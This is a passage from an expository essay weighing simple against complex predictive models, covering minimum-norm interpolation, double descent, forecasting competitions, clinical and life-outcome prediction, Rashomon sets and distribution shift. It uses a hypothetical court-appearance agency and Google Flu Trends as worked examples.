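The model y = ax + bz perfectly fits a single data point with x = 2, z = 1 and y = 5 whenever 2a + b = 5. If a and b start at zero, the model predicts 0 and misses by 5. Each training step raises a by the step size times the current miss times x, and raises b by the step size times the current miss times z. With a step size of 0.1, for example, the first step gives a = 1 and b = 0.5, which halves the miss, and the second gives a = 1.5 and b = 0.75. Since a always grows twice as fast as b, they settle at a = 2 and b = 1. This is the perfect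 fit with the smallest norm. Its squared norm, a² + b², is 5, compared with 6.25 for a = 2.5 and b = 0, and 25 for a = 0 and b = 5.

The same thing happens with more data. Every step adds some multiple of the training inputs to the coefficients, and Zhang and colleagues show that the only perfect fit built from such multiples is the one with the smallest norm. The result depends on the starting point, though, because someone who started at a = 0 and b = 5 would already have a perfect fit and would stay there.

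A small norm keeps predictions from changing too fast away from the data. The values a = 10 and b = −15 also fit the point, because the two large terms nearly cancel there. At x = 2 and z = 2 they give a prediction of −10, while the smallest-norm fit gives 6. But if the true values were a = 0 and b = 5, the right answer would be 10, and the smallest-norm fit would be off by 4. Whether the fit that gradient descent finds predicts well therefore depends on the true values.

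A smaller norm does not reliably indicate a lower test error in practice either. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits perfectly with a smallest-norm method and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a standard filter halved the error to 0.6%, although it raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

### Counting parameters by their effect on new predictions

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that some double-descent plots put two different quantities on one axis. In their experiment with decision trees, Belkin and colleagues increased the number of leaves in a single tree until it could grow no further, then added more trees and averaged the predictions. Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied leaves and trees separately. Adding leaves to a fixed number of trees gave an ordinary curve with at most one dip,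 and adding trees with a fixed number of leaves lowered the error until it levelled off. The peak appeared only at the switch from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier could move or remove it.

Linear regression has a similar switch, but it is harder to see. Curth and colleagues prove that when there are more features than data points, the smallest-norm fit is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step combines the features into n new ones, where n is the number of data points, without using the outcomes. The second step runs an ordinary regression on the new features. Once there are more than n original features, adding more improves the combinations, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at n.

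They therefore propose a different way to count parameters. All the methods they studied predict a new outcome as a weighted sum of the training outcomes. For each new case, they square the weights and add up the squares. They then average these sums over the new cases and multiply by n, the number of training points. With 20 training points, a model that always predicts the plain average has one parameter by this count, and a model that copies the outcome of the nearest point has 20. When they plotted test error against this count, the curve with a second descent became a traditional U.

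By this count, the regression with ten coefficients in the table above has about 22 parameters, and the one with 200 has about two. The second is effectively a very simple model and may underfit for that reason. Patil and colleagues needed an estimate of prediction error to calculate their count, which appeared in the section on Akaike's theorem. For linear regression, Curth and colleagues need only the inputs, so their count could in principle be independent evidence of accuracy. However, it measures only a model's sensitivity to noise, not how much of the real pattern the model misses.

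This defence of the U-shaped curve requires abandoning the raw number of parameters as a measure of complexity. It also doesn't cover deep networks, which Curth and colleagues deliberately left for later work.

### Do networks favour simple functions?

Several researchers attribute the success of deep networks to a built-in preference for simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues review the main versions of this explanation. Wilson (2025) holds that benign interpolation needs only a flexible family of functions, training that requires a close fit, and a preference for the simpler functions among those that fit. Part of his evidence is that he and Izmailov had earlier reproduced the random-label results with Gaussian processes, which shows that benign interpolation is not unique to neural networks. Gaussian processes are statistical models that can fit almost any data but strongly favour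 smooth functions.

Wilson builds on work by Goldblum and colleagues (2024) and describes the preference as one for low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. He also presents a theorem that gives a tighter bound on the generalization gap for functions with shorter programs. Mingard and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view through a Bayesian analysis of how probable each function is before training. They argue that much more of this prior probability falls on simple functions, and that this explains why networks predict well.

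A toy network shows how such a preference can arise without anyone designing it. Suppose the network has two yes-or-no inputs, x and z, coded as 1 and 0, and flags a case when b + ux + vz is above zero. Let u and v each be −1, 0 or 1, and let b be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. There are 36 settings of u, v and b, and 16 possible rules. Twelve settings flag every case, and another twelve flag none. The remaining twelve settings each produce a different rule, such as "flag when x is yes". No setting produces the last two rules, which are "flag when exactly one input is yes" and its opposite. A setting picked at random would therefore produce one of the two constant rules two times out of three.

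Research on linear models and simplified networks suggests how a simple function can also fit noisy data perfectly. Bartlett and colleagues (2021) describe the fitted function as the sum of a simple part, which is useful for prediction, and a spiky part, which fits the noise at the training points and does little harm to predictions elsewhere.

### The explanatory gap

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that networks may have such preferences but deny that this explains why they predict well. The classical theorems connect the capacity of a family to the generalization gap, whatever process generates the data. The new accounts rely on properties of individual functions, such as a small norm or a short program. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects these properties to good prediction, and they call this missing step an explanatory gap. They argue that calling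 the properties "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an application of Ockham's razor.

Their objection is stronger because the simplicity of an individual function depends on the language that describes it, as with the circle that had two equations. In the toy network, suppose x records whether a person lives in the north of the county and z records whether the hearing is there. If people tend to miss hearings in the half of the county where they don't live, the right rule is "flag when exactly one input is yes", which the network can't produce. If the clerk had instead used z to record whether the hearing is in the half where the person doesn't live, the files would contain the same information, but the right rule would be "flag when z is yes", which the network can produce.

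The smallest norm has the same weakness. If z in the gradient-descent example is a length of 1 centimetre, recording it as 10 millimetres would change the smallest-norm fit's prediction at the new point from 6 to about 9.8. An ordinary least-squares line fitted to many points would give the same predictions in either unit.

Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity can reply that switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator. That amount matters little for very long programs. But a translator may be longer than the programs we want to compare, so switching languages can still reverse which of two short programs is shorter.

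The gap seems real, though the classical guarantee doesn't ensure accurate predictions either, because even the best model in a simple family may predict poorly. The agency would at least notice a poor family of scorecards from its high training error, but a network with the wrong preference may fit every training case, so its training error wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Three attempts to close the gap

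One could justify a preference for simple functions by claiming that the world itself is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a fundamental principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this metaphysical assumption is too strong to support at such a general level. They add that the success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but that we can't then use the world's simplicity to explain that success unless we have another reason to believe the world is simple.

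People may also make the data simple when they choose categories, standardize measurements and assemble collections. Webb similarly observed in 1996 that people who set up learning problems look for inputs that are related to the outcome in ways the available models can capture. This explanation is plausible for the agency, since clerks record age and missed dates partly because they expect them to matter. It explains less about text from the internet, which people mostly wrote for other purposes.

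The last option is to justify the preference separately for each kind of data. Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue that real photographs share particular statistical regularities, which deep networks are well suited to find. This is the most convincing of the three options because researchers can measure the regularities and check whether networks use them. But an explanation that works for photographs doesn't justify a general rule or give the agency reason to expect the same success with court records. Teney and colleagues report that standard networks' preference for simplicity suits images but can be inadequate for data in tables.

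### Compressing a trained network

Compression bounds come closest to a theorem about an individual network. Someone first fixes a code that describes networks in zeros and ones, before seeing the data. The earlier guarantee for a family of N models divided the permitted risk of failure equally among them. A compression bound gives larger shares to networks with shorter descriptions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for a network with a description of K digits is then at most

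√((K ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

where m is the number of training cases. With 50,000 cases and δ = 0.05, a network with a million weights of 32 digits each has a limit of about 15, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. If someone can compress the trained network to 5,000 digits without changing its predictions, the limit falls to 0.19.

Unlike capacity, this bound can distinguish networks trained on true labels from networks trained on random ones. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information. A network that reproduces them all will almost never have a much shorter description, and at that length the bound is above 1.

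Zhou and colleagues (2019) and Lotfi and colleagues (2022) used more refined versions to get meaningful limits for real networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these limits are tight only if the networks that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the chosen code. Lotfi and colleagues expect such short descriptions because real data are highly structured, which is again an assumption about the data.

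The reply is a fair criticism of the explanation, but the guarantee doesn't need the assumption. Once someone has found a short description of a network in a code fixed beforehand, the guarantee holds for that network whatever process generated the data. A different code could favour quite different functions and give equally valid guarantees, so the guarantee doesn't show that one kind of simplicity is special.

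It would not help the agency much in any case. With 2,000 training cases, a limit of 0.1 requires a description of about 52 digits, while the scorecards in the earlier family of a million needed 20. A test on 1,000 fresh cases gives a tighter limit without any compression.

### What the agency can infer from millions of parameters

A large parameter count alone is not evidence that a model will predict poorly, though it can be a warning when combined with other facts. If the agency fitted a linear regression with 1,900 coefficients to its 2,000 cases, under the same assumptions as the table above, noise would add about 19 times its own variance to the expected squared error of each new prediction. With 20,000 coefficients and the smallest-norm fit, noise would add only about a tenth of its variance, although the regression might miss more of the real pattern. The agency would therefore need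 to know how the vendor fitted the model and how well that method suits court records before drawing any conclusion from the count.

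## Comparisons of simple and complex models on real prediction tasks

The agency can look at how simple and complex models have done on real problems, since it can't tell from a parameter count how well a vendor's network will predict. Forecasters have compared the two since at least the 1980s, and researchers in medicine, sociology and seismology have also made such comparisons. Simple models predict as well as complex ones surprisingly often, mostly where the outcomes are noisy, but in some fields they can't match them.

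### The evidence for simple forecasting up to 2015

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, reviewed 32 papers with 97 comparisons. The simpler method was more accurate, or about as accurate, in 81 of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average.

Green and Armstrong call a forecasting method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, however many variables it has. One of their simple models predicts US presidential elections from 27 equally weighted variables taken from regression models. Its error was 48% lower than the typical error of those regression models. The result fits Akaike's theorem, because equal weights fixed in advance leave almost nothing to estimate.

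The 27% figure is less impressive than it looks, because many of the comparisons behind it compare a few good simple methods with the average of many complex ones. This affects the results from the M competitions, a series organised by the forecaster Spyros Makridakis in which entrants predict the same data. Green and Armstrong estimate that the simple methods' errors were 34% lower than the complex methods' in the first competition (1982), 27% lower in the second (1993) and less than 1% lower in the third (2000). They suggest that by the third, contestants had stopped entering the complex methods that failed badly, which anyone choosing a complex method today would also avoid. Green and Armstrong describe their assessments as crude and don't claim that their overall estimate is definitive.

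### How the M4 and M5 competitions changed the picture

The fourth competition, M4, ended in 2018 and used 100,000 time series. The University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that the six entries based purely on machine learning all did worse than a benchmark that averaged a few simple statistical forecasts, and five of them also did worse than a seasonally adjusted forecast of no change. But the winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a classical method that averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. His percentage error was almost 10% lower than the benchmark's.

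A better simple method would have narrowed the accuracy gap between the simple and complex methods. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, note that the two best M4 entries were about as accurate as the median of four statistical forecasts.

The M5 result was harder to dismiss. In 2020, 5,507 teams forecast four weeks of daily sales at ten Walmart stores. There were 30,490 series, one for each product in each store, and the organisers also scored totals at levels such as department, store and state. They divided each error by the typical size of past day-to-day changes in that series, and gave more weight to series that brought in more money. YeonJun Im, an undergraduate, won with gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. He trained 220 such models and averaged six of them for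 each series.

The table compares his errors with those of the best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks, a version of exponential smoothing. The benchmark's errors are derived from the percentages Makridakis and colleagues report.

| Level | Number of series | Exponential smoothing | Winner | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sales together | 1 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 53% |
| Department within a store | 70 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 21% |
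| Product across all stores | 3,049 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 5% |
| Product within a store | 30,490 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 3% |
| Average of all 12 levels | 42,840 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 22% |

The complex method won by a wide margin on total sales but only narrowly on sales of single products. Sales of one product in one store are mostly zeros and small numbers that vary by chance, which no method can predict. Much of this random variation cancels out in the totals, so a better model can detect the weekly patterns and trends that remain.

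Some of the winner's advantage also came from having more information, so the 22% doesn't measure the benefit of complexity alone. The leading teams used prices, promotions and holidays, and trained their models on many products at once, while exponential smoothing treated each product's history separately. Among the benchmarks, adding promotions and special events reduced the error of one exponential-smoothing method by 6%. Similar additions reduced the error of ARIMA, a classical method that predicts each value from recent values and recent errors, by 13%.

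An ordinary user of complex methods should not expect this result either. Only 415 teams, or 7.5%, beat the exponential-smoothing benchmark, and most teams' errors were more than 13% higher than the benchmark's. Another 257 teams had a submission that would have beaten the benchmark but chose a different one for the final evaluation. An organisation without a strong modelling team could reasonably have kept exponential smoothing.

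### Forecasting with pre-trained networks

The newest complex forecasters are time-series foundation models, large networks trained on many series and then applied to new ones without further fitting. One of them, TimesFM-3, has 330 million parameters and was released by Google in August 2026.

Such a model is hard to compare fairly with a classical one because its training data may include the test data. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, cite a finding that only about 6% of 401 evaluation datasets were absent from the training data of all 22 models examined. They therefore generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes and used TimesFM-3 and several classical methods to predict the next 12 steps of each.

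Neither TimesFM-3 nor the classical methods did better overall. TimesFM-3's average error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method for any combination of process and series length, while every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times the best for some combination. The worst classical failures came on seasonal series that covered only two cycles, too few to estimate the seasonal pattern. With four or more cycles of data from a seasonal ARIMA process, automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. This is unsurprising, because ARIMA had the right form and the researchers gave it the length of the season.

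Results on real data were similar. On 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, TimesFM-3 was about as accurate as the entries that had finished fifth to seventh. On 101 economic series recorded after its documented training data ended, it was statistically level with the classical methods. TimesFM-3 seems to be a safe choice for short forecasts when little is known about a series, though someone who knows the right classical form can do better by using that form. It is less clearly safe at longer horizons, since all three foundation models tested wrongly predicted a decline between 25 and 48 steps ahead in a series that had levelled off.

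### Medicine and the lives of children

The agency's problem is closer to clinical prediction, where a model estimates the probability that a patient has or will develop a condition. The usual simple model is logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total to a probability. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models* (Christodoulou et al., 2019) compiles 282 comparisons from 71 studies and uses the AUC to measure accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

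In 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in performance between machine learning and simpler models was zero. In the other 137, machine learning did clearly better, by an amount equivalent to raising an AUC from 0.75 to about 0.81. This suggests that flaws in the studies, such as letting information from the test patients influence the fitting, produced much of the apparent advantage. However, the 95% interval for the average of zero is wide enough to include a true difference of about 0.03 in either direction from an AUC of 0.75.

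Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2021) later found similar flaws. They reviewed 152 studies that used machine learning for clinical prediction and rated 87% of the analyses as having a high risk of bias. Both reviews predate the pre-trained models now available for tables of patient data, so they don't show how those models compare with logistic regression.

The Fragile Families Challenge avoided many of these flaws by testing all entries on the same hidden data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports the results from 160 teams, which were given nearly 13,000 variables about 4,242 American families, recorded between a child's birth and age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers' benchmark was a regression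 with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education, her marital status, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it.

The best submissions were only slightly better than this benchmark. They explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in each of the other outcomes. Explaining 20% of the variation reduces the typical error by 11% compared with predicting the average for everyone.

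Lundberg and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why outcomes were hard to predict. They concluded that we should expect many life outcomes to be hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets. A survey that ends when a child is nine can't record what happens at 14. The agency's predictions will probably be limited in a similar way, since its files don't include events such as a defendant's flat tyre on the morning of a hearing.

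### Thirteen thousand parameters against two

In 2018, DeVries and colleagues published *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*. They divided the ground around past earthquakes into small cells and trained a neural network with 13,451 parameters to predict which cells would have aftershocks. On earthquakes not used in training, the network had an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.583 for a standard criterion based on the change in stress along faults.

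The following year, Mignan and Broccardo matched the network's performance with a two-parameter logistic regression (*One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, 2019). They also showed that the distance from the ruptured fault and the amount it had slipped were enough to predict about as well. The improvement from 0.583 to 0.849 was real, but it didn't require a complex model, because the older criterion was a poor predictor for this task.

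DeVries and colleagues deserve some credit for the simple model. They had reported that a few simple measures of stress accounted for more than 98% of the variation in their network's predictions, which made a two-parameter formula a natural thing to try next.

### Boosted trees, tabular networks and readable curves

Court files, like patient records, are tabular data, with a row for each person and a column for each input. For years, gradient-boosted trees were usually the most accurate models for such data. Since 2025, networks pre-trained on many artificial tables have been serious competitors. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) reported that TabPFN, one such network, outperformed tuned boosted trees on datasets of up to 10,000 rows.

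TabArena, a public benchmark that Erickson and colleagues introduced in 2025, supports part of this claim. They selected 51 datasets from more than 1,000 candidates and found that pre-trained foundation models did best on the smaller ones. Boosted trees still performed well, and other neural networks matched them when given enough computing time and combined into ensembles. The agency's dataset of 2,000 cases is small enough that a foundation model may well be the most accurate option.

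The simple competitor can be an additive model instead of a scorecard. An additive model uses a separate curve for each input, such as one showing how risk changes with age, and adds the values together. A caseworker can look at every curve. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In TabArena's first results, however, an additive model ranked behind the leading boosted trees.

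These findings conflict less than they seem to, because TabArena ranks models by how often one beats another, as chess ratings do, regardless of the margin. A model that always wins by a tenth of a percentage point will rank far above its rival, but an agency might gladly give up that much for a model it can understand. The agency needs to know how large the difference is on its own data.

### Why so many models tie

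In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described a regression problem with 30 candidate inputs. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of them, and many of the resulting models may fit almost equally well while leading to quite different conclusions about which inputs matter. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set is now the usual name for all the models in a family whose error is within some small margin of the best.

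Noise makes the Rashomon set larger. Suppose chance reverses 25% of the outcomes in the agency's problem, because some people who would have come fall ill and some who would have stayed away get a ride. A model that would be wrong for a share e of people without these reversals is wrong for a share 0.25 + 0.5e with them. The network's error of 28% therefore corresponds to an e of 6%, and the scorecard's error of 30% to an e of 10%. Noise has halved the gap between them, from four points to two. With a margin of two points, the Rashomon set around the network includes every model that would have been up to four points worse than the network without noise.

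Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, argue that a large Rashomon set (the set of models nearly as good as the best) probably contains a simple model. The simplest version of their argument treats a small family of simple models as a random draw from a much larger family. If 1% of the larger family is nearly as good as the best, and the small family has 500 members, the chance that none of the 500 is that good is 0.99^500, or less than 1%.

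Simple models aren't a random draw. If the right rule depends on an interaction that no scorecard can express, all 500 could predict poorly. Semenova and colleagues also give versions of the argument that assume instead that every model in the larger family has a simple model close to it. That assumption is more realistic, but someone still has to check whether it holds for the data.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why analysts with noisy data tend to end up with simple models. Noise makes complex models overfit more, so an analyst who uses cross-validation will choose a smaller family of models, such as shallower decision trees. In a smaller family, a larger share of the models usually performs nearly as well as the best one.

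Rudin's claim is mainly about tabular data whose columns already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. It doesn't seem to me to support a general defence of simplicity, and she doesn't offer it as one. A single pixel in an image means almost nothing, so a useful model of photographs has to build up edges, textures and shapes from thousands of them. People also nearly always agree on whether a photograph shows a cat, so noise in the labels can explain little of a model's error, and a 10% error rate looks much worse than a 1% one. Language and protein structure are similar in this respect, and no scorecard comes close to the accuracy of large networks on either.

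Even when two models tie on average accuracy, they can make different predictions about the same person. The network and the scorecard could differ on as few as 2% of people, if the network is wrong only about people the scorecard also gets wrong, or as many as 58%, if they are never wrong about the same person. The choice between tied models can therefore change who gets a visit from a caseworker.

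### How a comparison can mislead

Researchers who propose a complex model have a reason not to spend much time improving the models they compare it with. In *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025), most of the pre-trained models clearly beat both baselines on records of business and hospital processes. But one baseline only repeated the last seasonal cycle, and the other, a boosted-tree method called XGBoost, had a higher average error than the first on at least three of the four datasets. The study did not compare the pre-trained models with ARIMA or exponential smoothing.

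A comparison can include good baselines but put them at a disadvantage. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) includes both of those classical methods but, to limit computation, fits them to at most the latest 200 observations, which is just over eight days of hourly data. The study also caps the season length at 24, so a classical model of hourly data can represent a daily cycle but not a weekly one.

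Reviews cover only published work. A paper on a new network that lost to logistic regression may never appear, which would make complex models look better than they are. Bias can also favour simple models. Green and Armstrong introduced a journal issue about simplicity and rated the simplicity of the methods themselves, though they also repeatedly asked for contrary evidence. Competitions are less affected by selective publication because the organisers publish the scores whoever wins. The best score out of thousands will still reflect some luck, but luck can't explain the M5 results, where each of the top 50 teams beat the benchmark by more than 14%.

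Good test data are hard to get. *It's TIME* (2026) uses 50 fresh datasets to reduce the risk that a pre-trained model has already seen the answers, and *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) scores forecasts made before the events happen. Neither precaution ensures that test conditions differ from training conditions. M5's test weeks came right after the training period and covered the same products in the same stores. Fragile Families tested its models on other children from the same study. A model that wins under these conditions has shown that it can predict similar cases, but the agency would need other evidence before using it in a county with different courts.

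### Dubova's reassessment

Results like these have led some scientists to question the preference for simplicity. Dubova and colleagues distinguish two kinds of parsimony that people often confuse. Parsimony by constraints means having low capacity, and parsimony by components means having few causes, variables or mechanisms. Quantum electrodynamics, for example, has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is parsimonious by constraints but not by components.

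They argue that constraints help prediction when they reflect real knowledge and hurt it otherwise. If most new drugs have no effect, then assuming that an untested drug does nothing is a sensible starting point. The same assumption about aspirin's side effects would be a mistake, because we know that aspirin affects the body in several ways. Simple models of slowly drifting brain activity can show rhythms that aren't there. They see little evidence that complex models predict human behaviour, including reoffending and the Fragile Families outcomes, better than simple models with a few important variables.

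Their examples on the other side include protein folding and climate forecasting. Climate scientists combine dozens of models from different groups, including some that contradict each other, rather than picking the most economical model that fits. Averages of several methods have also done well in the M forecasting competitions from the beginning. Green and Armstrong count averaging as simple because anyone can understand it, whereas Dubova and colleagues call an ensemble complex. Their disagreement is more about what counts as simple than about what predicts well.

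Dubova and colleagues also question the usual advice to simplify models for small, noisy datasets. They cite the success of some models with far more parameters than data points, but this is weak support because that success depends on a fitting method that suits the data. In the Santa Fe Institute's *A sharp look into Ockham’s razor* (2025), Dubova says that the standard justifications for parsimony "haven't stood the test of time". The paper itself makes the milder claim that simplicity and complexity are complementary tools. Its chosen examples show that a universal preference for simple models would sometimes give worse results, but not how often.

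Scientists usually begin with a simple model and add to it when it fails. The most useful suggestion from Dubova and colleagues is to do the reverse, first fitting a complex model to find out how much structure the data contain and then looking for a simple model that captures most of it. Psychologists did this with about 40 million moral judgements from an online experiment, using a machine-learning model to improve simpler theories of how people decide. The aftershock research also went in this order, though one team fitted the complex model and another found the simple one.

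The agency could do this by training boosted trees or a pre-trained network on part of its own files and using the score on the rest to estimate how much accuracy is available. If the best complex model gets 72% and the scorecard 70%, an additive model might recover some of the difference. If the complex model got 90% instead, the agency would know that the scorecard was missing something important, and it could look for the missing input before deciding whether to give up on a readable model.

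## Whether simpler models hold up better when conditions change

The agency can compare models on its own files, but those files cover only past cases. AIC's penalty, learning theory's guarantees and ordinary held-out tests all assume that new cases come from the same process as the old ones. People oversee models largely because that assumption may fail. A caseworker who checks flags is probably most useful in the month after a court changes its procedures, before anyone has refitted the model. Evidence that simple models predict well under stable conditions doesn't show which model to trust then.

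### Three ways conditions can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was fitted on and the data it is used on. Sometimes only the inputs change. If the agency takes over a county with many more defendants over 60, its model will be applied to combinations of age and court history that are rare in the agency's files. A 65-year-old with two missed court dates may be as likely to miss court as before.

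The relation between input and outcome can also change. When a court starts texting reminders, people who used to forget their court dates begin to show up, so a past missed date becomes a weaker sign that someone will miss another.

Finally, acting on a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose 60% of flagged people would miss court without intervention, compared with 20% of the others, and visits from caseworkers cut the flagged group's rate to 15%. A model refitted on that year's records will rate people like those in the flagged group as less likely to miss court than everyone else, and the agency will stop visiting them. The records don't show what would have happened without the visits. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) explains more generally that observational data alone can't separate what usually accompanies an input from what would follow if someone changed it. The pneumonia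 model in the next section was trained on records with this flaw.

### A line and a curve that agree on every case

Suppose the agency's files cover only people who have missed zero, one or two dates, and that 10%, 20% and 30% of them missed the next one. Two formulas fit these figures exactly:

| Previous missed dates (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line: 10 + 10x | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
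| Curve: 10 + 10x + 5x(x − 1)(x − 2) | 10% | 20% | 30% | 70% |

For someone with three missed dates, the formulas differ by 30 percentage points. The curve still fits perfectly if we replace its 5 with −5, but it then predicts 10%. If no file has more than two missed dates, we can't tell which formula is right from held-out tests or even a million more files. Economists call this an identification problem, one that doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

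Many people would choose the line and predict 40%. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) object to such uses of Ockham's razor. Choosing the simpler hypothesis adds an assumption about the unseen cases without adding information about them.

Dominitz and Manski use the example of an election poll from May 2024, in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump but the response rate was below 1.4%. If we assume nothing about the nonrespondents, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. To arrive at 54.4%, we have to assume that nonrespondents had the same preferences as respondents. Dominitz and Manski grant that the simplicity of such an assumption has a surface appeal, but it picks one possibility out of all the logically possible ones, whatever the context.

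They recommend weaker assumptions that someone can defend, even if the answer is a range. If we had good reason to think the two groups differed by at most five points, Trump's support would be between about 49% and 59%. Similarly, the agency might assume only that a third missed date doesn't lower the risk, which would put the answer between 30% and 100%.

Using the whole range can change the decision. Suppose a visit costs $25 and is worth $50 multiplied by the person's risk of missing court. At the line's estimate of 40%, the visit is worth only $20, so the agency wouldn't make it. But across the range, an unnecessary visit loses at most $10, while failing to visit could forgo as much as $25. Under the minimax-regret rule, which Dominitz and Manski find appealing, the agency picks the action with the smaller worst-case loss, so it would make the visit.

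The objection seems logically right, and it applies equally to anyone who picks the curve. The agency may have good reasons to expect risk to rise steadily, perhaps from another county's files, but then those files support the line, and its simplicity adds no further support.

Physics offers the best examples of simple formulas that extrapolate well. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) notes that a network trained only on smooth fluid flow would predict turbulent flow very badly, while the Navier–Stokes equations cover both. The paper argues more generally that symbolic models extrapolate better than networks, but its analysis assumes an "Occam's razor hypothesis", so it can't answer the objection.

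*ViSymRe* (2024) reports a direct test of methods that search for a formula. The researchers fitted models on one range of inputs and tested them on a range twice as wide. The formula-finding methods beat three standard machine-learning methods, but many of the formula-finding ones had fitted noise and did much worse outside the original range than inside it. The test also favored formula-finding methods, because the researchers could widen the range only by sampling from functions they already knew.

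### Google Flu Trends and last week's figure

In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used 45 search queries, selected from 50 million, to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. In its first test season, its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The model then failed to predict the swine flu outbreak of 2009. A revised version with about 160 queries overestimated the share of visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google closed the service in 2015.

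Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that has no parameters and predicts that this week's share of doctor visits for flu-like illness will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points and Google's was 0.38. The CDC later revises its figures, so the rule would have had slightly worse data at the time. With the first published figures, the rule's error was 0.27 and Google's was 0.42.

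Katsikopoulos and colleagues present this as a success for simple, transparent rules. But they also tried an equally simple rule that repeats the figure from the same week a year earlier, and its average error was 0.73, almost twice that of Google Flu Trends. The successful rule also had an advantage unrelated to simplicity, because it used the latest CDC report and Google Flu Trends did not.

In a reply, *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, Castle (2021) argues that the rule did better because it adapts. Suppose a weekly figure varies around an average of 10 with a noise variance of 1, and the average then jumps to 14. A model that always predicts 10 has an expected squared error of 1 before the jump and 17 in every week after it. The rule, which repeats last week's figure, has an error of 2 in ordinary weeks, because last week's noise adds to this week's, and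 18 in the week of the jump. If the jump comes halfway through a year, the errors total 468 for the fixed model and 120 for the rule. In a year without a jump, the fixed model does better, with a total of 52 compared with 104 for the rule.

Both forecasters are extremely simple, so simplicity can't explain why one recovers and the other doesn't. Castle adds that repeating the last figure is hopeless while an epidemic grows exponentially. If cases double every week, each weekly forecast will be half the true number.

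A complex model can also adapt to changing conditions. In *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) combined past flu figures with up to 100 search terms and refitted their model every week on the previous two years of data. On average, the model kept only 14 of the terms in any week. The table shows average errors as multiples of the error from repeating the last CDC figure, so a value below 1 means a smaller error than repeating that figure would give.

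| Period | Google Flu Trends | ARGO |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 swine flu | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 2010–11 season | 1.26 | 0.57 |
| 2011–12 season | 3.28 | 0.75 |
| 2012–13 season | 5.03 | 0.65 |
| 2013–14 season | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 2014–15 season | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| March 2009 to July 2015 | 1.83 | 0.65 |

ARGO beat the rule in every period. Google Flu Trends beat it in three of the six, although Google may have fitted a later version to the 2009 weeks, which would make its figure for that period look too good. Yang and colleagues designed ARGO after seeing where Google's model had gone wrong, and they tested it on past seasons, so its lead might be smaller in live use. Still, ARGO's results show that search data were useful when someone kept checking which searches still tracked the flu.

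Google's engineers blamed the overestimates of early 2013 on news reports of a severe season, which they said had led people to search for flu-related terms for an extended period, according to a statement quoted in *Continuous Artificial Prediction Markets as a Syndromic Surveillance Technique* (2020). The relation between searching and being ill had changed. *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* (2017) points out that the search engine may also have affected its own data. If it suggests to someone who types "cough" that they may have flu, that person may run more flu searches, which then count as signs of an epidemic.

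### Simple models in new settings

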